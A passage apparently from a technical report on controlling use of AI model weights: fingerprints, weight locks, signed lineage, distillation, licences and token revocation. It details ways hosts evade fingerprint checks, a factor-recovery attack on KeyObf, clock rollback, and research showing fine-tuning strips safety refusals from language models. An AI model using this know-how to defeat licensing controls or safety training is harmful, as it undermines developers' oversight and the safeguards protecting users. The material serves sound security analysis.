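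Lost fingerprints raise the host's chance of escaping above the earlier figure. If only 70 per cent survive and the provers don't know which, the host that hides 10 per cent of its queries escapes 50 questions about 2.7 per cent of the time, not 0.5 per cent. The platform may also want more than one match before it takes a deposit, because an unrelated model can match a fingerprint by chance. When answers are drawn from three candidates, Nasery and colleagues' guarantee allows this up to a third of the time. If the platform required three matches, the same host would escape about 11 per cent of the time even if every fingerprint survived. Asking more questions would lower these figures but use up the fingerprints faster.

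### Hosts that hide the fingerprints

If each host receives a copy with its own fingerprints, several hosts can compare their copies' answers and reply only when the answers match. A fingerprint that is in only one copy would then never appear in a reply.

Cheng and colleagues answer this by giving each fingerprint to many copies. Suppose at most three hosts collude. The developer divides all the copies into four groups and creates four fingerprints, each missing from a different group and present in the other three. Three colluding hosts can belong to at most three groups, so at least one fingerprint is in all of their copies, and the hosts will give the expected answer to it. That clears the group without the fingerprint, and the developer can divide the remaining copies and repeat the test. For 1,000 copies, this would take about 120 fingerprints if the developer could add them during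 the search. It takes more because they have to be inserted in advance.

This works against hosts that follow a simple rule, such as unanimity or a majority vote. If the hosts can respond however they like when their copies disagree, the scheme in *OML* needs fingerprints for every possible group of colluders. With 1,000 copies there are about 166 million groups of three, and Cheng and colleagues accept that the scheme would need too many fingerprints to be practical.

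A single host can do much the same damage. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that has the weights and knows the method but not the secret pairs. Their attacks defeated every check in eight of the schemes, including the one that allowed 24,576 fingerprints, and 94 and 65 per cent of the checks in the other two. The models remained useful to ordinary users. Broadly, the schemes are vulnerable because the host controls everything that passes between the model and the user, and because memorised questions and answers tend to look different from normal ones.

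These results are especially damaging because some of the researchers behind them also helped design OML and the larger fingerprinting scheme. Asking more secret questions does not help if the host can hide every answer, but fingerprints can still catch a host that takes no precautions. The same paper cites Llama3-V, a model released in 2024 without credit to the model it was derived from. Its makers withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' answers.

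### Locked weights and customer credentials

Researchers working on locks have mostly tried to make the model perform badly without a secret. Cheng's slides explain why they don't train a network to check signatures. Changing one bit of a message changes its signature completely, but training works through small adjustments and requires a way to tell whether each one helps. A network can learn to respond to a permission made of smoothly varying numbers, but an attacker can then find a counterfeit by making small adjustments to those numbers.

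Most schemes therefore use a fixed secret. *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 of them. Some swap the positions of weights and need a key to swap them back. Others slightly alter the few weights that matter most, or require a "passport" or a special pattern in the input. Eight of the 17 could also distinguish between customers. In one, the developer distils a separate model for each customer that works only with that customer's serial number. The survey found almost no research on how to attack these schemes.

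One of the schemes it covers resembles OML's input-bound permission. A second network adds a faint pattern to each image, and the locked model answers correctly only if the pattern matches that image, so a pattern copied from another image doesn't work. However, the customer receives the network that makes the patterns and can use it on any number of images. Binding a permission to an input therefore limits use only if the issuer alone can create permissions.

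Pei and colleagues' LymphNode, published in 2026, adds fixed interference to the model's internal values and cancels it when the input contains a hidden 32-bit credential. In one test, an image classifier was 94.5 per cent accurate with the credential and 13.6 per cent without it, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. But Pei and colleagues assume the model runs in a trusted environment and the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. A hospital that could edit the model could delete the interference.

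### A separate credential for each customer

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, another scheme that tries to lock the model with ordinary cryptography. The developer multiplies the weights of a chosen layer by a number *α* between 0.1 and 0.4, which shrinks that layer's output. A later step must multiply by 1/*α* to restore the correct values. KeyObf splits this correction into two factors, one stored in the model and the other kept out of it. If *α* is 0.25, for example, the correction is 4, and the developer could store 0.2 in the model and keep 20 secret.

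The developer uses a master key to derive a different key for each customer, then encrypts the list of secret factors with that customer's key. The encrypted list is the customer's credential, and it also contains the customer's identity, the model's version and a hash of the model package. The software decrypts the credential, checks that these details match and uses the factors to correct the calculation. Everyone uses the same model file, so the developer only has to issue another credential to add a customer.

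This scheme protects the model more than a simple wrapper would. When Song and colleagues bypassed the credential check, the model produced useless output because the factors were still missing. With a valid credential, average accuracy across six small image classifiers was almost unchanged, at 71.38 per cent compared with 71.39. The whole scheme nearly doubled the average running time, from 209 to 391 milliseconds, but almost all of the increase came from hiding the model's structure rather than from the credential. An analysis tool could still extract 48.9 per cent of the weights.

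Song and colleagues also tried to find the missing factors by trial and error, using 100 labelled images and at most 2,000 guesses. With 10 factors, all three attempts restored most of the model's accuracy, but none did with 88 or more. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker with a copy of the model can make millions of guesses.

The design may also make the larger search unnecessary. Even with 352 secret factors, the model applies corrections in only 10 places, and in each place every pair of factors multiplies to the same number, 1/*α*. If an attacker can read the stored factors from the file, guessing 1/*α* for each place gives all the secret factors. That leaves 10 unknowns, and the search recovered that many every time. Song and colleagues did not test this attack.

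More importantly for the hospital's allowance, every credential decrypts to the same list of factors, even though each customer has a different key. A hospital that recorded the decrypted factors from its computer's memory could give them to a clinic, which could use them without a credential of its own. Song and colleagues assume that customers do not share their keys or credentials, and they leave revocation and limits on the number of uses to future work.

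### Why a revealed secret keeps working

Any fixed lock with a reusable secret has the same problem. If *s* is the secret, then *L*(*x*, *s*) gives the right answer for every *x*, so *s* works as well for scan 1,001 as for scan 1, and in every copy of *L*.

The developer cannot revoke *s* either. It can lock the next version of the model with a new secret, but anyone who kept the old file and the old secret can keep using them. Refusing to renew a customer's credential has no effect on someone who already has the secret inside it. Giving each customer a separately locked model with its own secret can help the developer trace a leak, but anyone who obtains both can still use the model.

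OML's permissions would avoid this because each one covers a single input. If a hospital published the permission for one scan, nobody could use it to read another, and the developer could stop a customer by refusing to sign more permissions. But a customer who can edit the model to remove the permission check no longer needs permissions.

Hardware that keeps a reusable secret from the customer must also use the secret internally. If a chip passed *s* to ordinary software, the customer could copy it on the first use, and a counter that stopped the chip after 1,000 uses would no longer limit use of the model. Song and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, NNSplitter, that alters some of the weights and stores in a TEE the information needed to repair them. The TEE then has to protect only a small part of the model, which suits devices with little secure memory.

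The exposed part of a model can still reveal a lot. Song and colleagues cite 2024 research showing that designs that split a model between a TEE and ordinary memory are vulnerable when the attacker knows the public model the developer started from. A later design, TEESlice, resists this attack by having the developer choose, before training begins, what the TEE will protect.

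## Whether derived models inherit the controls

The locks described so far protect one fixed set of weights. If the hospital fine-tunes its chest-scan model on images from its own scanners, the new file has a different hash, so the old token no longer matches it. The training may also have damaged any check built into the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that a model can lose some of its safeguards when somebody fine-tunes, merges or compresses it, even if it still performs as well as before.

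A derived model inherits a control if running it requires a token that grants no more than the parent's token does. If *P* is the set of operations the parent's token permits and *C* is the set the child's token permits, then *C* ⊆ *P*. The token for a model merged from two parents may permit only operations that both parents' tokens permit, so *C* ⊆ *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂. Expiry dates and device restrictions can only be kept or tightened, as when a customer narrows a token.

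The allowance also needs a rule that all child models draw on the parent's balance. If each child had its own 1,000 scans, the hospital could make ten quantised copies and run 10,000 scans on them.

Developers also need to agree on which models count as children. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution defines two models as related if one started from the other's trained weights, learned from the other's outputs, is a mechanical transformation of it (such as quantisation or merging), or is an exact copy. Models linked by a chain of these steps are also related. Models that share only an architecture or training data are not, so Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are not parent and child, although Meta released them together.

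### One base model and four descendants

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the base model, merges the result with a model that finds fractures, quantises the merged model to fit a cheaper machine, and trains a student model on the quantised model's reports. If the fine-tuned model exists as plaintext weights on an ordinary computer, nothing makes it or the later models require a token.

| Child | Does its maker need the parent's plaintext weights? | If the hospital makes it on an ordinary computer | If an approved program makes it inside a TEE |
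|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Yes | The enforcement point sees nothing, and the child needs no token | The enforcement point sees the training, and the child can leave encrypted |
| Merged model | Yes, for both parents | The same | The same, if both developers release their keys to the TEE |
| Quantised copy | Yes | The same | The same as for fine-tuning |
| Distilled student | No | The enforcement point sees only ordinary scans, and the student needs no token | The student can leave encrypted, but the hospital can train another one outside |

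An adapter is easier to control than a complete fine-tuned model. The adapter file does not run on its own, so a hospital that has only the adapter and an encrypted base model still needs a token for the base. The developer could let the hospital keep the adapter unencrypted. This control fails once somebody leaks the base weights, because the adapter works equally well with the leaked copy.

Comparing hashes does not make a derived model inherit the controls. It stops a hospital from running a model it has lawfully quantised, but it does not stop someone from running the same quantised copy on a machine that has no checker.

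### A separate right to derive

The token for the chest-scan model let the hospital run it but not fine-tune it or export its weights. A developer that wants to allow fine-tuning should grant it as a separate right, because each run produces one report, whereas one fine-tuning job produces a model that can write any number of reports. The token could name the approved training program and limit how many fine-tuned models the hospital may make.

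With the key broker and TEE described earlier, a fine-tuning job could run as follows:

1. The hospital sends its encrypted training scans to the TEE and presents a token that permits fine-tuning.
2. The broker checks the measurement of the training program and releases the parent's key to it.
3. The program decrypts the parent, trains the child and computes the child's hash.
4. It signs a lineage record containing both hashes, the operation and its own measurement.
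5. It encrypts the child with a new key and sends that key to the broker over a protected connection, together with the record.
6. The broker links the child to the parent's balance and conditions. The hospital receives the encrypted child.

The hospital can store this file anywhere but needs the broker's permission to open it. If the hospital later quantises the child model, an approved quantisation program can repeat the procedure, and the new record will refer to the child's hash.

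To merge two models, the TEE needs keys from both developers at once, so both have to approve the same merging program. Either developer could then stop the merged model from running by withholding permission. This follows from the rule that a merged model may be used only in ways that the controls on both parent models allow, but it makes the merged model risky for a hospital to depend on.

Letting the hospital train a child model is also riskier for the developer than letting it run the parent, because the developer has more code to review and the hospital chooses the training data. A mistake that exposed the child's weights would, in most cases, also expose nearly everything valuable about the parent. A child can also inherit the use limit, needing a valid token for every scan, and still lose its parent's safeguards, so the developer may want to test each child before the broker registers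 it.

### Signed lineage

Existing model signatures can verify a model's files but can't show whether it was derived from another model. OpenSSF, a group that works on the security of open-source software, has a format for signing a list of the hashes of every file in a model package. A hospital can use it to check that it received exactly what the developer published. If someone fine-tunes the model, the signature no longer matches, but the check would fail in the same way for an unrelated model.

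A lineage record has to connect two hashes. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, March 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from a model's training data through its weights and deployment to each answer it gives. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data.

The draft's record for quantisation gives the hashes of the original and quantised weights, the method, a hash of the tool, and the largest and average errors in each layer. A checker can reject a copy whose errors are unusually large, which may be a sign of tampering. But if an attacker prepares the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out malicious behaviour, the errors can look normal and the checker can miss it. Sharif cites research in which attackers hid malicious behaviour in quantised models that passed standard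 security checks, with a success rate of 88.7 per cent.

The draft has no record for fine-tuning or merging. Its structure would not fit a merge, because each record refers to one predecessor and a merged model has at least two. The signatures use P-256, an elliptic curve that Chrome will soon stop accepting from certificate issuers. The IETF has not adopted the draft as a standard, and this version expired on 2 October 2026.

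The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), still a preliminary specification, connects a model's lineage to the release of keys. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its test suite covers the lineage of derived models, and an optional link to OpenSSF's format ties a model's signed origin to the weights named in the manifest. Key release is the more useful place to check lineage, because a broker can refuse to release a key if a derived model's record is missing or wrong.

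A lineage record cannot control a model derived from plaintext weights. Whoever made the model can publish it without a record, or claim to have trained it from scratch, and it will run without a key from the broker. To prevent that, the hardware would have to block every model without an approved record, which would require something like the list of permitted models discussed for licensed chips.

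### ADALOC, a lock designed for updates

Fine-tuning can break a lock even when nobody is trying to remove it. Most of the locks that need a secret protect a small share of the weights. When a developer fine-tunes the locked model for a new task, the other weights learn the task too, and the model then works without the secret.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, proposed ADALOC to avoid this. It confines all new learning to the secret weights:

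1. In each layer, the developer ranks the neurons (or, in an image network, the filters) by the sum of the absolute values of their weights, and selects the top 5 per cent.
2. The positions and values of the selected weights become the access key. The developer replaces them with zeros and distributes the rest of the model.
3. An authorised machine puts the missing values back, which restores the model.
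4. To update the model, the developer trains only the weights in the key. Customers receive new values for those weights and keep the rest of the file.

Wang and colleagues tested six architectures. Three classify images (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-V2) and three classify text (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa). They compared ADALOC with earlier locks on only one of them, ResNet-152. They created the key with the model trained on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned the model on other sets of images. The hardest was CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, so random guessing is right 1 per cent of the time:

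| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| ADALOC | 88.88% | 1.02% |

Authorised users lose little performance on image tasks under the restriction. ADALOC was within about 3 percentage points of full fine-tuning in every image test, and sometimes did better. It did worse on some text tasks. On a test of tweet sentiment, for example, DeBERTa scored 66.2 per cent with ADALOC and 74.5 per cent with full fine-tuning.

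The models were small by current standards. ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights and the standard BERT about 110 million, so the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples is more than 600 times as large as either. A key containing 5 per cent of that model's weights would take up 7 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. None of the six models generates text, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on models that do.

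Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the locked weights and some training data, knows the architecture, and may fine-tune, prune or distil the model or add adapters. They also assume that the key is safe in a TEE or similar storage, and they exclude attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key. They tested only fine-tuning and relied on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker for the other attacks.

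In that test, an attacker with up to 20 per cent of the training data restored accuracy to at most 28.3 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 6.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The Fashion-MNIST result is suspiciously low, because a simple classifier trained from scratch on a fifth of that training set (12,000 images) usually exceeds 80 per cent. An attacker would have done better by training a new model, so the low accuracy is probably due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the lock.

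The mathematical argument for the lock also does not show that the model stops working; the evidence for that comes from the experiments. Wang and colleagues show that removing a share *α* of the weights in each of *L* layers lowers a limit on how much the outputs can vary to (1 − *α*)ᴸ of its original value. But a classifier chooses the category with the largest output, and shrinking all the outputs equally leaves that choice unchanged.

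ADALOC lets a developer update a locked model without locking it again each time, but it doesn't force customers to keep the lock when they update it. A hospital that obtained the key values could restore the whole model, fine-tune every weight and keep an unlocked derivative.

### Making merging and editing fail

A developer that cannot make derived models require a token might try to prevent people from creating them. Researchers working on this start from a model that anyone can run, so their methods restrict derivation but not use.

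Merging usually starts with models that different people fine-tuned from the same base *W*₀. A simple merge of two such models, *W*₁ and *W*₂, is

*W* = *W*₀ + *λ*₁(*W*₁ − *W*₀) + *λ*₂(*W*₂ − *W*₀)

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much of each model's new learning to include. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, try to make the result useless. Their method, MergeGuard, first trains the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads what it has learned over many small changes. It then partly reverses some of those changes. The model can tolerate this by itself, but its abilities collapse when a merge dilutes the remaining changes and mixes them with another model's.

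With MergeGuard, a merged image model's accuracy at recognising traffic signs fell from 86.78 to 12.19 per cent. After merging, the accuracy of Google's Gemma2 fell from 69.6 to 1.52 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 64.02 to 21.34 per cent on programming. The protected models lost less than 1.5 per cent of their accuracy when used alone. Two attacks designed to get around the method failed.

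Chen and colleagues assume that anyone merging a model protected by MergeGuard lacks the resources to retrain or distil it, and they leave out models fine-tuned with LoRA. These are large exceptions, because LoRA is the most common kind of adapter and a working model can always supply outputs for distillation. MergeGuard also has no key that would let a paying customer merge the model.

*Secret Coordinates*, a project report by Choi from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a method that does have a key. Many different sets of weights compute the same function. If two layers compute *BAx*, the developer can choose a secret rotation *R* and publish *RA* and *BR*ᵀ instead. The rotation cancels out because *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity, so the model gives the same answers.

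Certain small edits become harder to make in the published weights. Suppose a useful edit strengthens some of the *d* internal features and weakens others. This takes *d* numbers in the original weights, but in the published weights it is spread over nearly all *d*² entries of a table. Choi proves that if the strengthening and weakening average out to zero, someone who tries the *d*-number edit without the key captures on average only 2/(*d* + 2) of the useful edit. With 4,096 features, that is about 0.05 per cent.

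An ordinary LoRA adapter of sufficient rank gets around this obstacle, because the rotation does not increase the rank the adapter needs. Full fine-tuning and distillation also get around it, as Choi acknowledges. A hospital would probably use one of these three methods anyway, so the key mainly protects against edits that few customers need.

### Defences that give way under longer training

The best evidence on whether published weights can resist fine-tuning comes from safety research. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 defences against this. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful answers, and others to make it lose its general abilities if someone trains it on them.

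Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each protected model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at its release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The six protected versions of Llama-3.1 trained at the highest rate ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the unprotected version's.

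The VAA defence held on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But the protected Zephyr was already less capable than the unprotected one before the attack, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 on general tests. Some of the other attacks succeeded only by damaging the model, which would also frustrate an attacker who wanted a useful one.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order of events. The developer has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train. Each defence assumes that the attacker is limited, for example to a few training steps or small changes to the weights, but nothing enforces that limit after release.

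The same disadvantage applies to a developer that wants to stop unlicensed fine-tuning, although the experiments did not test that. Stopping it is probably harder than defending a model's safety training, which requires blocking only one kind of training data. A hospital adapting a model to its scanners without a licence would use data that looks ordinary.

### Distillation

Distillation is harder to control than any of these operations because the student contains none of the parent's weights. It can happen even when encryption, TEEs and lineage records all work perfectly. Each time the hospital submits a scan, the counter records one use and the hospital receives a report it is entitled to keep. If the hospital trains a student on these reports, the enforcement point could detect only an unusual pattern of requests.

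The developer could sign every report, as Sharif proposes, to prove which model wrote it, but the hospital can discard the signature and train on the text. The developer could also return less information, such as a diagnosis without the probabilities behind it. Or it could sell its own small student model in encrypted form, which might leave a lawful customer little reason to make one. Even with all these measures, the hospital could still train a model on the reports it has paid for.

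Large distillation campaigns have already happened. Sharif describes one, dated February 2026, in which three AI laboratories opened more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with a frontier model to copy its abilities.

Sharif does not report which query limits applied or whether they slowed the laboratories down, but the figures show why a limit on each account is weak. They average about 670 exchanges per account, which is within the hospital's allowance of 1,000. With a limit of 100, the laboratories would have needed 160,000 accounts for the same number of exchanges. A use-counter therefore makes distillation harder only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get, so identity checks matter at least as much as the count. Anonymous tokens make these checks harder unless the issuer verifies who is buying them.

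Copying a model built for a narrow task also takes far fewer answers than copying a general-purpose model. In the earlier image-classifier experiment, 50,000 answers were enough to make a usable copy. A limit low enough to prevent such copying could interfere with a busy hospital's ordinary work.

A student model often derives from two others, because its developer can start from an existing open-weight model and train it on the outputs of another. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that DeepSeek's distilled models fall under both its own MIT licence and the licences of the models they started from. They also examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form whether they trained a model on another model's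 outputs. A developer looking for unlicensed students will therefore usually have to test models to find them.

### Tracing a child after its release

If a suspected child's weights are public, an investigator can compare them with the parent's. Cisco has released a free tool that does this by computing fingerprints from the weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution* (2026) proposes a test for fine-tuned models. The test compares the parent's knowledge with what the child has kept and discarded, and treats a consistent match as evidence of descent.

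Comparing weights does not help identify a distilled student, because it shares no weights with its teacher. The two are still related under Cisco's definition, but the proof would have to come from the student's maker, a reproducible record of the training, or respected outside analysis. When the evidence is unclear, Cisco labels the models independent, which benefits developers who hide their distillation. It argues that a false accusation does immediate harm, whereas later checks may still catch a missed relationship.

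The investigator may also have no access to the weights, because the suspect offers the model only as an online service. Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, developed a test for that case. It applies to models that generate pictures:

1. The investigator asks the service for several images from the same prompt.
2. For each image, a program estimates how many independent ways the model could vary it slightly and still produce a realistic picture.
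3. The investigator compares the distribution of these estimates with the distribution for the base model. A large difference suggests a different model.

Cheung and colleagues tried this on five LoRA adaptations and five unrelated models. The AUROC measures accuracy as the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The F1 score, another measure of accuracy, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases caught.

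| Question | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the base model or an adaptation of it, rather than an unrelated model? | 0.855 | 0.800 |
| Is this the unmodified base model, rather than an adaptation? | 1.000 | 0.943 |

A developer looking for unlicensed derived models needs an answer to the question with the lower scores. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 20 per cent of unrelated ones, and that 10 of 1,000 online services use a derived model. The test would flag 8 of those 10, but also 198 of the other 990, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged services would be using a derived model. The test could help a developer decide where to look more closely, but it would be poor grounds for cutting off a customer.

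Ten models are also a small sample. Cheung and colleagues assumed that the service's owner used standard LoRA and did not try to hide the adaptation. The test is sensitive to how strongly the adapter affects the base model, and the owner can change that strength.

### Licence terms that disappear downstream

Developers who publish their weights usually rely on a licence to pass restrictions on to derived models. Chae and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the 500 models they studied had an explicit licence, but only 21.2 per cent mentioned a policy on acceptable use. Most used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights to use and modify and so leave little room to restrict what a model is used for. Chae and colleagues add that courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, which makes it less certain that a licence binds the maker of a derived model.

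Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, measured how often licence terms survive by tracing 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it, and then to an application on the software-sharing site GitHub. Licences written specifically for machine learning, such as Meta's licence for Llama, can prohibit uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. These licences survived 55.8 per cent of the transitions from dataset to model, but only 4.2 per cent of those from model to application, where a permissive licence replaced them in 77.9 per cent of cases.

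StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind. Of the 321 applications built on it that declared a recognisable licence, 314 had dropped the StarCoder licence's terms.

The sample favours popular models and includes only those whose makers declare their training data, about 7 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues also compared licence labels, not the full legal terms. Dropping a label does not cancel the original obligations, but a hospital that installs the application may never learn that the model's developer prohibited medical use.

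## Expiry, renewal and revocation

A developer that learns of a forbidden use of its model will want to stop it. People use the word "revocation" for three different ways of doing that:

- **Cancelling a token.** The developer announces that a token the hospital already has is no longer valid, and enforcement points refuse it once they hear.
- **Refusing the next token.** The hospital uses up what it has, then gets no more.
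- **Taking back the model.** The hospital loses weights or a key that it already holds.

A developer can always decline to sign another token, and it can revoke an existing one if the revocation reaches the enforcement point. After plaintext weights leak, these are the only controls it has left. They affect only people who still need tokens, and they cannot make anyone give up a copy of the weights.

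### Lists, expiry dates and renewal

The best evidence on revoking authorisation and refusing to renew it comes from website certificates, because their issuers have tried every main method on a very large scale.

The oldest method is a revocation list. The authority publishes a signed, dated list of the serial numbers it has cancelled, and the browser checks the list before trusting a certificate. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, by Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, explains that this works only if the authority updates the list often, the browser has the latest version, and the browser refuses the certificate when it cannot get that version. In practice browsers "failed open", meaning they accepted the certificate when the check failed, so an attacker who could block the list could keep using a stolen certificate. In a study the paper cites, more than 30 per cent of cancellations came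 within two days of issue, so a weekly list would have left many bad certificates working for days.

A browser can instead ask the authority about one certificate at the moment of use. This slowed browsing, since 91.7 per cent of the lookups in another study took more than a tenth of a second, and browsers still accepted certificates when they could not reach the authority. One reason was that a traveller at an airport may have to open a payment page before any other connection works, including the one to the authority. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, closed its online checking service in August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each check revealed to the authority which site somebody was visiting.

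Topalovic and colleagues proposed certificates that last only four days. The authority revokes one by not issuing a replacement. Browsers already reject expired certificates, so this method "fails closed", meaning that access ends unless the authority renews it. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* announced certificates valid for 160 hours and called ordinary revocation unreliable. Most Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, but industry rules will limit all of them to 47 days from March 2029, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

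Required renewal can limit how much a model is used as well as how long. The hospital gets an allowance of scans, and the software stops when the allowance runs out unless the developer has signed a new one. The Weight Custody Manifest's renewal rule also requires use to stop if no renewal arrives. A revocation list that fails closed has much the same effect. If the hospital's checker stops whenever its list is more than a day old, the hospital needs a new signed message from the developer every day.

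Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that whoever relies on a certificate should decide how recent it must be, since they bear the risk of a mistake. That doesn't work for permission to run a model in the hospital's basement, because the hospital runs the checker but the developer is harmed if it accepts a revoked token. The developer therefore has to build the recency requirement into the approved software.

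Cancellation is also possible without a network. In Kuri's Vouchsafe system, a cancellation is a signed message that identifies an earlier token, and a checker that has the message ignores that token. But the party making a request normally supplies the tokens that support it, and a hospital has no reason to supply a message cancelling its own token, so someone else has to get that message to the checker.

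| Method | What the enforcement point needs | What happens offline | What happens if the clock goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | A recent list | Revoked tokens keep working if it fails open; everybody stops if it fails closed | An old list looks current |
| Short expiry | A trustworthy clock | Tokens work until they expire | Expired tokens work again |
| Renewal of a use allowance | A counter that nobody can roll back | The model runs until the allowance is gone | Nothing, unless the token also has an expiry date |

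### Setting the clock back

Suppose the hospital's token expires on 7 June. On 8 June an administrator sets the server's clock to 2 June, and the token passes the date check again.

The checker could store the latest time it has read from the clock and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier one. That record needs protection from rollback, just as a use-counter does. Even then, the administrator can slow the clock, or switch the server off and restart it with the clock set to a minute after the last recorded time. A seven-day token might then last seven days of running time spread over several months.

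A better source of time is a server that signs the current time together with a nonce from the checker. The nonce prevents the hospital from replaying an old answer. The hospital can still delay a new one, so the checker should reject answers that take too long. This method needs at least an occasional connection. Kuri's system has to work without one, so he makes expiry dates optional, for applications that have a reliable clock.

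The alternative is to count something other than time. Chip licences that grant clock cycles do this, and so does an allowance of scans.

Clock errors can also cause valid tokens to be rejected. Topalovic and colleagues warn that a computer whose clock is wrong by a week may reject valid four-day certificates. If someone briefly sets the hospital's clock to 2030, a checker that stores the latest time recorded will refuse every token until 2030, unless the developer has provided a secure way to correct it.

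### How much use remains after a decision to revoke

Suppose the developer decides to cut off a machine that it cannot contact. If the enforcement point is honest, meaning that it follows its rules and nobody has rolled it back, the number of further scans *U* has a limit:

*U* ≤ min(*A*, *r* · *T*)

Here *A* is the total unspent allowance in the tokens the developer has issued to that machine, *r* is the most scans the machine can run in a day, and *T* is the number of days until the last of those tokens expires. If the machine has 2,500 scans left, can run 500 a day, and its last token expires in two days, it can run at most 1,000 more. Without a trusted clock, only *A* limits use, and the hospital can spread the 2,500 scans over any number of years.

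If someone has extracted the weights, there is no limit. The formula also starts from the developer's decision, so it leaves out whatever happened before the developer noticed the misuse.

Suppose 1,000 machines each have an allowance of 100 scans a day. The developer can issue daily tokens worth 100 scans, weekly tokens worth 700, or 30-day tokens worth 3,000. The worst moment to revoke is just after every machine has renewed, when no scans have been spent. If renewals are spread evenly and the machines use their allowances steadily, about half of the total is unspent at any moment.

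| Token | Scans left, worst case | Scans left, average | Latest stop, with a trusted clock | Worst case with four spare tokens per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 day | 500,000 scans over 5 days |
| Weekly | 700,000 | 350,000 | 7 days | 3.5 million scans over 35 days |
| 30-day | 3 million | 1.5 million | 30 days | 15 million scans over 150 days |

A trusted clock helps only when a machine is too slow to use up its allowance before the token expires. A machine that can run 500 scans a day uses up the full allowance of a 30-day token in six days, so the expiry date doesn't prevent any scans.

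### Stockpiled tokens

The last column assumes that each machine has saved four more tokens, dated to run one after another. A customer might save spares in case of outages, or because it expects the developer to cut it off. If the spares all expired on the same day as the current token, they would allow more scans but add no time.

Chip licences have the same problem. The licences in Petrie's firmware design have no expiry date, so an owner could save them to use after the regulator stops issuing new ones. He suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. If the developer issued each weekly token only after the machine had started on the previous one, the worst case would be two tokens per machine, or 1.4 million scans.

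His later design, with thousands of security blocks, requires every licence to be issued in response to a nonce from the chip, which makes licences harder to save as files. But each valid licence adds to a security block's allowance, so an owner who obtained several in quick succession could build up a balance inside the chip that lasts until the next restart. The issuer can prevent this by limiting how often it signs licences.

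Issuers can create stockpiles too. Topalovic and colleagues describe an authority that signs certificates in batches so it can keep its private key offline. Anyone who breaks into its distribution server then gets certificates covering a longer period, but these are useless without the website's own private key. An issuer can instead sign on demand, using hardware configured never to sign permissions that expire more than a few days ahead. This leaves the key connected to a network, but a thief who breaks in once gets only permissions that soon expire.

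### Outages, lost keys and mistaken refusals

The hospital's server cannot distinguish a developer that has refused to renew from one whose network is down. The developer could send a signed refusal, but a dishonest hospital would block it and claim an outage. Revoked customers can therefore use any grace period meant for honest ones.

Suppose a token lasts *L* days and the hospital renews it every *R* days. If the connection fails just before a renewal, the hospital can keep using the model for *L* − *R* days, so *L* must be at least *R* + *S* for it to survive an outage of *S* days. But if the developer revokes access just after a renewal, the hospital can still use the model for *L* days. With daily renewal and protection against a week's outage, the token must last at least eight days, and revocation can take that long to take effect.

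Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* advises websites to renew its 160-hour certificates every two to three days, which leaves at least 88 hours to repair a fault before the certificate expires. Petrie also proposes chip licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup for longer network failures.

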